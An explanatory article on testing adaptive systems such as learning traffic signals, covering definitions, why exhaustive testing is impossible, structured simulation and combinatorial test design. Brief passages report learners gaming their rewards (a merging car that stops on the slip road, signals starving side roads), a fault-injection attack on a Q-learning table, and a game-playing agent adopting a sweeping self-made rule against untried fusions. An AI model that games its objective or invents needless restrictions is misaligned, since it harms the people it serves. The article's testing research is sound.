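# Testing Adaptive Systems with a Limited Number of Tests, and the Risk That Remains

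## What is an adaptive system, and when is its adaptation undesired?

An adaptive system is a machine or program that changes its own behaviour during use, based on its past inputs and actions, to pursue its goals. For example, some traffic signals re-time their green phases as traffic changes. Some network monitors learn on site what normal activity looks like in the network they watch, and some software agents keep notes on past tasks and consult them before starting new ones. Engineers build adaptive systems because they cannot foresee every condition the systems will face.

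Adaptation also makes these systems hard to test, because what happens to a system after a test may change how it behaves. Time, money and computing power limit the number of tests, so testers have to choose a few situations out of a great many and then decide how much confidence the results deserve.

### Two definitions

In *Towards Systematic Testing of Complex Interacting Systems* (2019), René Schumann and Caroline Taramarcaz call a system adaptive when it can change its behaviour while it is running, based on its earlier reactions to its environment. The change must also benefit the system's internal goals, and the system assesses this benefit through an internal reasoning process. They add that adaptation has a direction and is neither random nor directly programmed, but that the designers cannot predict where it will lead.

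With a conventional program, a tester can restore the starting state, enter the same input again and expect the same output. In an adaptive system, earlier inputs and outputs have changed the internal state, so the same input may produce one response on Monday and another on Tuesday. Schumann and Taramarcaz point out that this unpredictability is limited, because an observer who knew the system's *history*, the ordered sequence of its inputs and outputs so far, could work out the response. Strictly, this holds only for a system with no built-in randomness, and many learning controllers occasionally take a random action to discover its effect. A tester therefore has to test histories rather than single inputs, and the number of possible histories is unlimited.

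*Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues at LMU Munich and Siemens, 2018) defines adaptation through improvement. It takes a list of environments E, each with a goal γ that a system either meets or misses and a fitness function φ that scores its performance. A version S′ is at least as adaptive as a version S if it meets the goal wherever S does and scores at least as high as S in every listed environment (φ(S in E) ≤ φ(S′ in E)). A series of versions S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on is an *adaptation sequence* when each version is at least as adaptive as all the earlier ones.

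A system is *self-adaptive* when it generates an adaptation sequence by itself. Gabor and colleagues write this as Sᵢ = S₀ ⊗ Sᵢ₋₁, where the improvement procedure inside the original system S₀ works on the latest version and yields the next. Programmers who release ever better versions of a system also produce an adaptation sequence, but the improvement then comes from outside the system. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that every system is trivially self-adaptive under this definition unless strict improvement is required, because a system that never changes is always at least as good as it was.

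The definitions differ on whether a system that gets worse still counts as adaptive. For Schumann and Taramarcaz, a change only has to pass the system's own assessment, which may be mistaken. For Gabor and colleagues, a version that scores lower in a listed environment breaks the adaptation sequence, so a system that gets worse by its own measure is not self-adaptive. People may dislike a change that meets either definition. The goals and the list of environments include only what somebody thought to specify, so a system can form an unbroken adaptation sequence while getting worse in a respect that nobody scored. Schumann and Taramarcaz's definition is more useful to testers because it still covers systems whose changes turn out badly.

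Software engineers often use "adaptive" more loosely. *Testing of adaptive and context-aware systems* (Siqueira, Ferrari and colleagues, 2021), a review of 102 studies, includes any system that modifies its behaviour or structure in response to changes in itself, its environment or its goals. Its standard example is a news website that adds servers when demand rises and, when it can't add more, sends readers images instead of videos. This website would hardly qualify under the narrower definition, because its designers wrote down those options beforehand.

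### Fixed, frozen and changing systems

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed-time signals, which follow a timetable based on past traffic counts, and actuated signals, which lengthen or shorten a green phase when detectors register vehicles. An actuated signal responds to traffic, but its rule for doing so never changes, so it is as much a fixed program as the timetable.

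Kwesiga and colleagues built a traffic signal controller by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. At a hypothetical four-way junction in a simulator, their controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the direction of travel, compared with a well-tuned actuated signal. Traffic engineers call such a controller adaptive because it adjusts so finely to the traffic in front of it. It is not adaptive in the sense used here, because its makers trained it once and then froze its *weights*, the internal numbers that training sets, so traffic in the street does not change them.

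A system of the changing kind goes on altering itself in service. The change may lodge in its weights, in a stored memory that it consults, or in its settings. SCOOT and SCATS, two control systems that together run more than 60,000 intersections worldwide, change their settings. Their makers keep the exact workings secret, but Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *FairSCOSCA*, reconstructed the principle from the published literature. After each cycle the system finds the direction whose green time was most heavily used and computes

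next green time = the smaller of (maximum green time) and (present green time + λ × D),

where D is the gap in use between the busiest and the least busy phase and λ sets the size of the step. Because each green time starts from the one before it, today's plan carries a trace of all the earlier adjustments. This is a mild form of adaptation: engineers wrote the adjustment rule and put a ceiling on its result, and only the settings it arrives at depend on the history.

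### A traffic signal that learns

A stronger form makes a convenient example. Picture a controller at the crossing of a busy main road and a quiet side road, with one goal: to get as many cars across as possible. It uses Q-learning, the kind of reinforcement learning that Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, ran on a simulated traffic light that goes on learning in operation. The controller keeps a table with a row for each traffic situation and a column for each action, such as "green for the main road". Every entry estimates how many cars will cross if the controller takes that action, with distant crossings counting for less than early ones. After each action it corrects the entry:

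new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward just received + γ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α sets how much weight the newest experience gets, and γ sets how much the future counts. If α is 0.1, the old estimate is 40 cars and the latest experience is worth 60, the entry moves to 42. Each action changes one entry, and the entries determine later actions.

Suppose a bridge closes elsewhere in town and the main road fills up every morning. A timetable would leave the queue standing, but the controller's estimates for long main-road greens rise, so it lengthens those greens and the queue clears. This is a desired adaptation, and the gains can be large. In a simulation of five junctions in the German town of Esslingen, with one afternoon's rush-hour demand, Riehl and colleagues recorded an average delay of 127 seconds under their reconstruction of SCOOT and SCATS, against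 325 seconds under a fixed cycle.

The same table also produces the undesired adaptation. Two cars are waiting on the side road while the main road has a queue. Each second of green lets more cars across on the main road than it would on the side road, and nobody crosses for several seconds whenever the lights change. The reward does not depend on how long the two drivers have been waiting, so holding the main road at green gives the higher reward for as long as the queue lasts.

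Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, warn that controllers that maximise throughput or minimise average travel time can leave roads with little traffic facing very long delays. Minimising total waiting time has the same problem, because one car that waits 200 seconds adds as much to the total as twenty cars that wait 10 seconds each. Their remedy counts a wait of w seconds as w + b × w². With b at 0.01, the single car adds 600 to the total and the twenty cars together add 220, so a policy that leaves one driver waiting a long time is penalised more heavily.

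Other simulations have produced the same pattern. Schutera, Smolarek and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed traffic light control at uncoupled intersections with real-world topology*, noted that different rewards lead to different and "mostly unwanted" policies, such as jammed lanes next to fast ones and flickering lights. Even with a reward that combined several measures, their controller still favoured overall flow over individual vehicles. In an extreme case from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a learning car that had to merge onto a motorway was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. It stopped permanently on the slip road, so the motorway traffic never had to slow down for it.

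Not every such effect is clearly undesired. In the Esslingen simulation, the reconstructed adaptive controller left side-road drivers with a median delay of 138 seconds and main-road drivers with 115, and Riehl and colleagues conclude that a pure focus on efficiency penalises the smaller roads. Under the fixed cycle, the medians were 338 and 318 seconds. The adaptive controller therefore more than halved the side road's median delay. The gap between the two roads hardly changed in seconds, but it grew from about 6 to about 19 per cent of the main-road median. The data cannot settle whether that is undesired, which is a question for the people affected, and some of them may not even use the junction. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) raises the possibility that a controller which clears one junction faster sends the congestion on to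 the next.

### Coding faults, changed surroundings and attacks

*Undesired adaptation* is a change that the adaptation mechanism produces while working as built, but that the system's designers, its users or others it affects would reject. If a resident complains that traffic on the side road has been waiting for half an hour, undesired adaptation is one of several possible causes of the wait.

A programmer may have swapped the cables or variables for the two roads, so that the controller counts main-road cars as side-road cars. This is a coding fault, and once someone finds and corrects the faulty line, the controller does what its makers intended. With undesired adaptation, there is no faulty line to correct. Schumann and Taramarcaz stress that in their two examples, a recruiting tool and a chatbot, the learning algorithm did what it should and the bias came from the data. Repairing undesired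 adaptation requires changing the goal, the experience or the limits on learning.

The traffic may also have changed while the controller stayed the same. Kwesiga and colleagues found that a controller trained on one pattern of journeys coped with similar patterns but did worse when demand was very different, whereas a controller trained on varied patterns beat the actuated signal even then. The first controller did worse because it met conditions it had not been prepared for, not because anything in it had gone wrong. One way to tell whether the traffic or the controller has changed is to bring back the old traffic, which is easy in a simulator. A frozen controller will perform as it used to, but one that has adapted may not. Schumann's earlier chapter on self-managing road systems, *Performance maintenance of ARTS systems* (2016), makes the underlying point that their performance depends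 on both the state of the environment and the adaptation they have made so far.

In an attack, someone interferes on purpose. Slooff and colleagues planted a single infinite value in the table of their simulated traffic light, and the accumulated waiting time rose 148-fold. The adaptation mechanism was no longer working as built. An attack is harder to separate from undesired adaptation when the attacker uses the ordinary inputs, for example by driving back and forth over a detector to teach the controller a false pattern. The mechanism then works as built but learns from misleading experience, so the attack produces an undesired adaptation.

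### The vocabulary of testing

Siqueira and colleagues describe traditional testing as pairing a fixed input with a fixed expected output. A *test* of an adaptive system has to be a run, in which the tester takes the system through some history and watches what it does. A run needs a *pass criterion*, a rule fixed in advance that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Average delay would be a poor criterion for the learning traffic signal, because it can improve while traffic on the side road stands still.

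More suitable measures exist. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) defines "maximum starvation" as the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds, so a tester could fail every run where that period exceeds, say, five minutes. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) limits how long a light may stay green. The green limit is simpler to check, but it doesn't measure how long drivers wait. At a junction with separate turning phases, a controller could respect the limit and still skip the side road.

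The *test budget* is the largest number of tests that time, money or computing power allows. Schumann and Taramarcaz mention that a single simulation run often takes several minutes; at five minutes each, a computer running continuously completes 2,016 runs in a week. Kušić, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Learning-based Controllers and How Structured Simulation is a Path towards Them*, therefore try to learn as much as possible about a system from a given number of runs. *Exhaustive testing* would mean trying every relevant input or, for an adaptive system, every relevant history. *Heuristic testing* tries a subset, chosen by a rule that is expected to help but does not guarantee finding every failure. Schumann and Taramarcaz classify their own method, which orders simulated scenarios, as heuristic because computing time limits the total number of tests.

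To turn test results into a statement about real use, a tester needs the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in practice. The *failure probability* is the chance that one run, drawn from that profile, ends in unacceptable behaviour. As an invented example, suppose that 98 per cent of the learning signal's days in service are ordinary, and that on one in a thousand of these it gives the side road too little green time. On the other 2 per cent, a nearby closure diverts traffic, and the signal fails in the same way on one day in ten. The failure probability is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.3 per cent, and two-thirds of it comes from the rare days. A tester who runs a hundred days in their natural proportions will see about two closures and quite possibly no failure.

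*Residual risk* is the chance and severity of the failures that remain possible after testing stops. Severity is part of the definition because half an hour at a red light is more serious for an ambulance crew than for a commuter. Schumann and Taramarcaz end their paper with one such risk, undesired adaptation. They plan to work on better testing tools first, and they say that techniques to keep a system from developing such behaviour still have to be worked out.

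## Why can't an adaptive system be tested exhaustively?

A tester would have to try every history an adaptive system could have to rule out undesired adaptation completely. This is impossible for several reasons, only some of which are specific to adaptive systems.

### The tree argument

Schumann and Taramarcaz draw the behaviour of a conventional system as a tree. The system starts at the root, a fixed initial state. Each input moves it along a branch to a new internal state, and after one or more inputs it reaches a leaf, where it shows the behaviour the tester wants to check. At a ticket machine, for example, the customer chooses a destination, chooses a class and pays, and the machine prints a ticket. The machine then returns to the root before the next customer arrives, so every customer follows a path through the same tree. If the tree is finite, a tester can follow every path to its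 leaf or, if there are too many, a random sample of them.

An adaptive system starts each sequence of inputs from the state the previous sequence left, rather than returning to its initial state. This continues for as long as the system is in service, so its possible histories have no fixed end. A tester cannot finish even one of them and can only try a finite beginning.

Schumann and Taramarcaz add that if the system has a single known starting state, its later states are countably infinite, so a tester could number them and work through them in order. With a finite list of inputs, for example, the tester could try every input history of length one, then every history of length two, and so on. This would eventually reach any given history, including one that ends in a failure. But the testing would never finish, and however many histories had passed, the tester still wouldn't know whether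 the next one would fail.

### Counting histories

An adaptive system can have too many cases to test even when their number is finite. If a system accepts ten different inputs and always answers the same input in the same way, ten tests cover everything it can do. If its answer depends on the last two inputs, there are 10 × 10 = 100 cases, and if it depends on the last n inputs, there are 10ⁿ. For n = 12, testing all 10¹² histories would take about 32,000 years at one test per second, or 9.5 million years at five minutes per test, as in many traffic simulations.

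More computers help less than one might expect. A million machines would get through the 10¹² histories in under 12 days, but if the answer depended on 18 inputs instead of 12, they would again need 32,000 years. Twelve inputs is also a short history. A traffic signal that makes a decision every ten seconds receives 12 inputs in two minutes, while the entries in a learning signal's table may reflect months of traffic.

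### More configurations, and no list of right answers

Munoz and Baudry (2009), in *Artificial table testing dynamically adaptive systems*, counted the cases for a small web server that reorganises itself as demand changes. It can switch a cache (a store of recently requested files) on or off, change the cache's size from 10 to 1,024 and how long stored files remain valid, and run 1 to 100 data servers. The cache sizes and server numbers alone give 1,015 × 100 = 101,500 configurations, plus 100 without a cache. Every further setting multiplies the total. A system with 20 independent on-off options has more than a million configurations, and one with 30 has more than a billion.

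The tester also has to vary the server's surroundings, which Munoz and Baudry describe by the number of requests per second, the number of files users can request and how widely the requests are spread over those files. They count a million distinct conditions, although the figures they multiply come to five million, and conclude that a full test would take at least 10¹² runs. That is roughly the number of ways to pass directly from one of a million conditions to another. This estimate is low because the server's rules also depend on earlier conditions, and the same conditions in a different order may leave the server in a completely different configuration.

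Testers also cannot always list the configurations in advance. Examples in the studies that Siqueira and colleagues reviewed include smart homes where someone installs a new sensor while the system is running, and systems that users customise themselves.

Even a tester who could run every case would need to know the right result of each. Munoz and Baudry note that programmers generally write the adaptation rules directly into the code, with no separate specification of what the system should do. Some rules also allow several acceptable results. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), write that an adaptive controller's exact state evolves through learning and cannot be observed, so it is difficult to say what output a test should produce.

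The right answer may itself depend on the history. *AstroMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents on spacecraft, contains two tests with the same current request and the same menu of actions. Their histories share 29 events and differ only in the seventh, which records a successful connection of a supply line in one test and a plan to connect it that nobody carried out in the other. The agent cannot tell the state of the line from what it can see at the time of the request, yet the correct action differs between the tests. The correct action is known in each case because both histories were written for the benchmark. To test a system that has been in service for a year, the tester would first have to reconstruct what happened.

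A general pass criterion avoids part of this difficulty. A tester can apply the rule "no driver waits longer than five minutes" without predicting which light should be green at any moment. But the rule detects only the kind of failure its author anticipated, so a controller that sends its congestion to the next junction would pass.

### What a reset removes

The computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program contains bugs but never that it contains none. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years.

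*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay, argues that the claim in its title is too sweeping, because trying every input does prove a function correct if the set of inputs is finite. A circuit that multiplies 3-bit numbers, for example, has only 64 possible multiplications, so a tester can quickly check them all. This proves the circuit correct because it always gives the same product for the same inputs. An adaptive system's answers can also depend on its state, so even if it has only ten inputs and answers them all correctly, the tester learns only that it answered correctly from the states it was in during the tests.

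Testers normally reset a program before each test, so that every test starts from the same conditions and a colleague can repeat any failure. Resetting an adaptive system also deletes its history, which may be what would have caused the failure. Suppose a tester runs a thousand simulated mornings and restores the learning traffic signal's original table before each one, so that every run simulates the signal's first morning. If the signal starts to neglect the side road only after three weeks of heavy traffic on the main road, none of those runs can show it.

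*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a study of how AI agents learn from playing unfamiliar games, describes a case of this kind. An agent that could fuse gems into better ones tried a single fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. By the fifth round, its standing instructions ruled out all second- and third-tier fusions, including combinations it had not tried. Its score had been stuck at 83 since the third round, though a single case cannot show that the rule was the reason. A tester who cleared the agent's memory before every round would never have seen the rule.

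Without resets, each test result depends on all the tests before it, and a failure on day 200 may be impossible to reproduce. In a simulator, the tester can compromise by running the system for some time, saving its complete state, and starting several tests from copies of that state. These tests begin from a real history, but only from the few that the tester saved.

### Ordinary programs have too many inputs as well

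Systems that don't adapt can also have too many cases to test, as Dijkstra's multiplier did. The infinite tree is also not quite literal, because a computer has a finite memory. The system running on it therefore has a finite number of states and must eventually return to an earlier one, but in practice there are still too many states to test. If the learning signal's table has 100 traffic situations, two actions and 32 bits for each entry, it holds 6,400 bits and could be in any of 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ states, a number with 1,927 digits. Ordinary programs that keep a database between uses can have just as many states.

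Adaptive systems are harder to test because the usual ways of coping with large numbers of cases stop working. Dijkstra's remedy was to reason from a mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. An engineer who knows that a circuit multiplies by adding shifted copies of one number can check the adding and the shifting instead of 2⁵⁴ products. An engineer can likewise check that a learning traffic signal's code corrects its estimates properly. But the code does not determine which road gets a green light on a given morning. That depends on the numbers in the signal's table, which it learned from traffic.

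Testers of ordinary software also divide inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups that the program treats alike, and try one input from each. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that to make testing an adaptive system manageable, engineers would need a similar way to group learned states and a way to measure how much of the learned range their tests had covered. As of 2016, the researchers knew of no technique for either.

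### When every case can be checked

A system with few states can be checked fully, because the tester can check single steps instead of whole histories. The tester puts the system into each state, gives it each possible input, and checks that the response is acceptable and that the new state is one of those tested. If every check succeeds, no history of any length can lead to an unacceptable response, because each step starts from a state the tester has already tested.

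A traffic signal that adjusts only two green times, each in whole seconds from 10 to 60, has 51 × 51 = 2,601 states. Testing every state in ten traffic situations takes 26,010 checks, or a little over seven hours at one check a second. More checks are needed if the criterion is that no driver waits longer than five minutes, because the state then also has to include how long the driver has waited so far. Counting that wait in whole seconds from 0 to 300 multiplies the number of checks by 301, to 7.8 million, which would take three months at one a second or about two hours at a thousand a second.

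Aircraft makers use the same idea. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes *gain scheduling*. Engineers work out a set of controller settings for each of a finite number of flight conditions, and the flight computer picks the set that fits the current speed and altitude. Engineers can test every set, in simulation and in flight, under the condition it is meant for. When the paper was written, this was the only kind of adaptive flight control that the FAA had approved for commercial use.

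Forgetting can also reduce the number of histories that need testing. If behaviour depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, all histories that end in the same steps lead to the same future behaviour. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves this for agents that play repeated games. A system with ten possible inputs whose answer depends on the last three needs 1,000 tests, plus 110 for the start of its service, when it has received only one or two inputs. At one test a second, this takes under 19 minutes.

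Many learning systems forget gradually and unevenly. With α at 0.1, each correction to an entry in the signal's table reduces the influence of earlier experiences on that entry by a tenth, so after 50 corrections about half a per cent of that influence is left. But the signal corrects an entry only when that situation comes up again, so what it learned from two football matches in its first year may still determine what it does at the third, several years later.

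Different histories may also call for the same behaviour. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), a paper on software agents that work in many steps, calls two histories *continuation-equivalent* if every allowed future input requires the same output after either of them. For example, two agents may search a program by different routes and still need to make the same correction at the end. This equivalence shortens the list of right answers that a tester needs, but the system may still behave differently after each history because it may have stored different things on the way.

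The history also no longer matters once a system stops learning. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) treats an agent as having stopped learning when it settles permanently on one of a set of fixed behaviours. A tester can then concentrate on that behaviour, if it really is permanent. The same work defines continual learning problems as those in which the best agent never stops learning, so a system that settles down in such a problem performs worse than it could.

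All these conditions limit the freedom that makes adaptation useful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe adaptation as a way to handle changes that are hard or impossible to deal with before a system is running. Engineers who can list and check every state have largely foreseen those changes. Jacklin similarly argues that no schedule of settings can cover aircraft damage, because a wing or an engine can fail in endless ways.

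### What a formal proof covers

*Formal verification* replaces tests with a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property in every case. In *model checking*, one form of it, a program explores every reachable state of a finite model and reports whether any is unacceptable. Jacklin notes that a controller that works with continuous quantities such as speed must first be simplified by rounding those quantities to a limited number of values. The result holds for the simplified model, so someone has to show that the rounding did not hide a failure.

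Control engineers more often use a Lyapunov proof, which needs no list of states. They look for a quantity that is zero when the aircraft is flying steadily and otherwise positive and shrinking, like the height of a ball settling to the bottom of a bowl. If they find one, the aircraft must return to steady flight after any disturbance the proof allows for. One proof can cover infinitely many histories, which no number of tests can do. But it does not guarantee how quickly the aircraft recovers or the controller learns, and a controller that learns too slowly may be useless in an emergency.

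Jacklin's more basic objection is that the proof relies on equations for how the aircraft responds, so it no longer applies if damage changes that response. Schumann and Taramarcaz leave formal methods aside partly because the formal model would have to include the environment. This adds barely manageable complexity, and the model of the environment must also be shown to be correct. Wilkinson and colleagues are more hopeful. They recommend relying more on analysis and simulation than on tests, because the range of learned states is too broad for testing alone, but they accept that this analysis is only as good as its models.

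The property being proved determines how much of the environment the proof has to include. An engineer can prove that the main road never gets more than 90 seconds of green at a time, whatever the table contains, by examining the few lines of code that end the phase. A proof that no driver ever waits longer than five minutes needs assumptions about how many cars arrive, whether drivers set off when the light changes and whether a lorry can break down at the stop line.

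Engineers can also leave the learning part out of the proof. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes an arrangement in which an uncertified adaptive controller flies the aircraft within set limits, and a certified conventional controller takes over when the aircraft reaches them. The engineers then have to verify the limits and the conventional controller, but not everything the adaptive one might learn. However, Rushby would remove the limits for a damaged aircraft, which leaves open how the system should recognise the damage and decide to switch.

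## How can a limited number of tests cover as much as possible?

A tester who can do only a few hundred runs has to decide which histories to try. One approach is to estimate how likely each history is and test the most likely ones first. Another is to list the settings that can vary and choose runs so that every small combination of settings occurs at least once.

### Testing the likeliest cases first

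Schumann and Taramarcaz call their method *structured simulation*. The tester runs the adaptive system in a simulator that supplies its inputs, and starts with a *base scenario* that describes normal conditions. Ideally, the tester has calibrated this scenario by adjusting the simulator until its output matches real measurements.

The tester then writes *modifiers*, rules that each change a scenario in one way. For the learning traffic signal, one modifier might increase main-road traffic by a tenth and another might add roadworks. Applying a modifier to the base scenario gives a new scenario, which can be modified in turn, so a few modifiers generate an endless tree of scenarios.

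The base scenario has probability 1, and each modifier added to it multiplies that by the modifier's own probability. If traffic growth has probability 0.3 and roadworks 0.2, the scenario with growth followed by roadworks has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Every modifier's probability is below 1, so adding a modifier always makes a scenario less likely.

This allows the tester to use a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. The program keeps a list of scenarios to test. It repeatedly takes the most likely one off the list, simulates it, and adds the scenarios that each modifier would make from it. No scenario added later can be more likely than the one just tested, so the tests run in order of decreasing probability. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their negative logarithms, which serve as the distances in the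 route problem.

The tester can therefore stop at any time and know that the scenarios tested so far are the most likely ones, or set a likelihood threshold in advance and test every scenario above it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A junction has three modifiers: main-road traffic grows by a tenth (A, probability 0.3), roadworks slow the side road (B, 0.2), and a new bus route opens (C, 0.1). At each step there is also a probability of 0.4 that the sequence ends with no further changes.

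Schumann and Taramarcaz do not include an ending. Without one, their figures rank the scenarios correctly but are not shares of real use, because in this example they would add up to 2.5. Multiplying each by 0.4 makes them add up to 1 without changing the order.

| Test | Changes, in order | Calculation | Share of all cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.4 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
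| 2 | A | 0.3 × 0.4 | 12.0% | 52.0% |
| 3 | B | 0.2 × 0.4 | 8.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 | C | 0.1 × 0.4 | 4.0% | 64.0% |
| 5 | A, A | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 3.6% | 67.6% |
| 6 | A, B | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 2.4% | 70.0% |
| 7 | B, A | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 2.4% | 72.4% |

Seven tests cover about 72 per cent of the probability. The other 28 per cent is spread over infinitely many longer or rarer cases, and each further test covers less than the one before. Reaching 80 per cent takes 15 tests, and reaching 90 per cent takes 60.

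Tests 6 and 7 end in the same surroundings, with more main-road traffic and roadworks on the side road. A signal with a fixed program would need only one of these tests, but a learning signal needs both because the order of the changes may affect what it learns. The tester can also save runs by checking the signal after every change. The run "A, A" then shows how the signal behaved in the base scenario and after a single increase, as well as after the second. Four runs (C; A, A; A, B; B, A) cover all seven cases this way.

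If the signal passes all seven tests, its failure probability is at most 27.6 per cent, provided that its behaviour depends only on its history and the probabilities are right. It could be that high, because the tests give no information about the remaining cases. Schumann and Taramarcaz write that a threshold lets testers choose a "level of confidence", but 72.4 per cent is the share of situations tried, not the chance that the signal is safe. If the simulator generates traffic partly at random, even the seven tested cases may need several runs each.

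### Comparison with random sampling

The usual alternative is Monte Carlo testing, which draws scenarios at random with the same probabilities as in real use. Schumann and Taramarcaz describe this as a rather blind search that is prohibitively slow when one simulation takes several minutes. On average, seven random draws in the example would include the base scenario almost three times, and the distinct scenarios drawn would cover about 53 per cent of the probability instead of 72.

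The advantage depends on a few cases being much more likely than the rest. If a thousand cases were equally likely, testing any seven of them would cover 0.7 per cent of the probability.

Random sampling is better at reaching unlikely cases. Each draw has a 28 per cent chance of falling outside the seven most likely cases, so about 28 of a hundred draws would test other cases, including some long sequences. The results can also be used to estimate statistically the probability of failure over all cases, including untested ones, whereas an ordered list of tests gives only the total probability of the untested cases.

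### What Schumann's group built

According to its web page, *Structured Simulation*, an HES-SO Valais-Wallis project that ran from 2015 to 2017 aimed to run adaptive controllers through many different sequences of conditions. The project's software generates scenarios, runs them and collects the results. It is not tied to one simulator, so users have to write some code to connect it to theirs. The group worked with researchers in Zagreb to connect it to VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator. They also connected it to a simulation of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours.

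In both cases, the software tested every scenario in isolation. Schumann and Taramarcaz concede that this is a significant limitation, since an adaptive system needs to be tested on whole sequences of scenarios. Their design included sequences, but as of 2019 they had not programmed them. The software could therefore find scenarios that a controller handles badly, but not failures that build up as the controller learns.

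Schumann and Taramarcaz also concede that they treat the modifiers as independent. At the example junction, roadworks on the side road may push drivers onto the main road. If the probability of traffic growth after roadworks were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the case "B, A" would have a probability of 4 per cent and tie with C for fourth place. They give no figures for how many runs their ordering saves in practice.

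The group's later paper, *Evaluation of Traffic Controller Performance via Systematic Exploration* (Kušić, Calvaresi and colleagues, 2024), tested a controller that lowers a motorway's speed limit when traffic ahead gets dense. The researchers simulated a 90-minute rush hour at demands from 2,500 to 4,000 vehicles an hour, in steps of 100, and fitted a curve to the total time that vehicles spent on the road. Where a result lay more than 15 vehicle-hours from the curve, the program added runs at finer steps, down to 25 vehicles an hour.

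The controller reduced the total time at demands between about 3,300 and 3,800 vehicles an hour and increased it in other ranges. This method concentrates its runs where results are hard to predict, regardless of how likely those conditions are. If a coarse first curve happens to fit every point, the program will stop and miss any irregularity between the points. The researchers therefore suggest that someone who knows how traffic behaves should build in extra runs.

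Liffey, Calvaresi and colleagues (2024) describe the same tool in more detail in *SimEx*. It handles one input and one output, and they expect the number of runs to grow significantly if more are added. The user has to choose how wide an area the program re-examines around a badly fitting point, and this choice affected the result. The speed-limit controller follows a fixed rule, and both papers leave learning controllers to future work, so neither adds the missing tests of sequences.

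### Covering every pair of settings

With *interaction coverage*, the tester lists the settings that can vary and chooses tests so that every combination of a few settings occurs at least once. This does not require any probabilities. The reasoning is that many failures need only a few particular settings to coincide. If a signal fails whenever it rains during the school holidays, any test that combines the two will reveal the failure, whatever the other settings are.

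A *covering array* of strength 2 is a list of tests in which, for every two settings, each possible pair of values appears in at least one test. In an array of strength 3, the same holds for every three settings and each possible combination of their values.

NIST (2019), the US standards institute, uses the example of ten effects that can each be on or off. Trying every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests. But there are only 45 ways to choose two settings out of ten and four ways to set each pair, which makes 180 combinations. One test covers 45 of them at once, and six well-chosen tests cover them all (1 = on, 0 = off):

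| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Test 1 turns every setting off, which covers "both off" for every pair. Each setting is then on in three of the other five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. Two groups of three out of five must overlap, so every pair is on together at least once. The groups also differ, so each setting in a pair is on at least once while the other is off.

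The number of tests grows slowly as settings are added. The same construction with eight tests covers every pair among 35 settings, which have about 34 billion combinations. Larger arrays are harder to construct, and IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* explains that finding the smallest possible array is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for it. Practical tools produce an array close to the smallest. They can handle dozens to hundreds of settings and leave out physically impossible combinations.

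How well this works depends on how many settings must combine to cause a failure. Six tests can cover at most 720 of the 960 combinations of three settings, so they may miss a failure that requires three. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, published in LogiGear Magazine, a trade publication for software testers, shows an array of 13 tests that covers all 960. It also reports results which suggest that methods of this kind can test software very thoroughly, but calls them "not conclusive". These results concern ordinary software, so they do not show how many settings have to coincide before an adaptive system learns something undesired.

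### Covering the order of events

A covering array does not account for the order of events. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) extends the idea to order. Each test puts all the events in a different order, and the set of tests is complete when every group of events of a chosen size has occurred in every possible order, with or without other events in between.

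Two tests, one running the events in any order and the other in reverse, cover both orders of every pair. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, but 14 tests cover every order of any three events and 72 cover every order of any four. Even with 80 events, 42 tests cover every order of any three.

To find these tests, the researchers' program generates many random orders, keeps the one that covers the most new sequences, and adds its reverse. Because the program always adds tests in such pairs, the reverse of any uncovered sequence is also uncovered, so the second test covers as many new sequences as the first.

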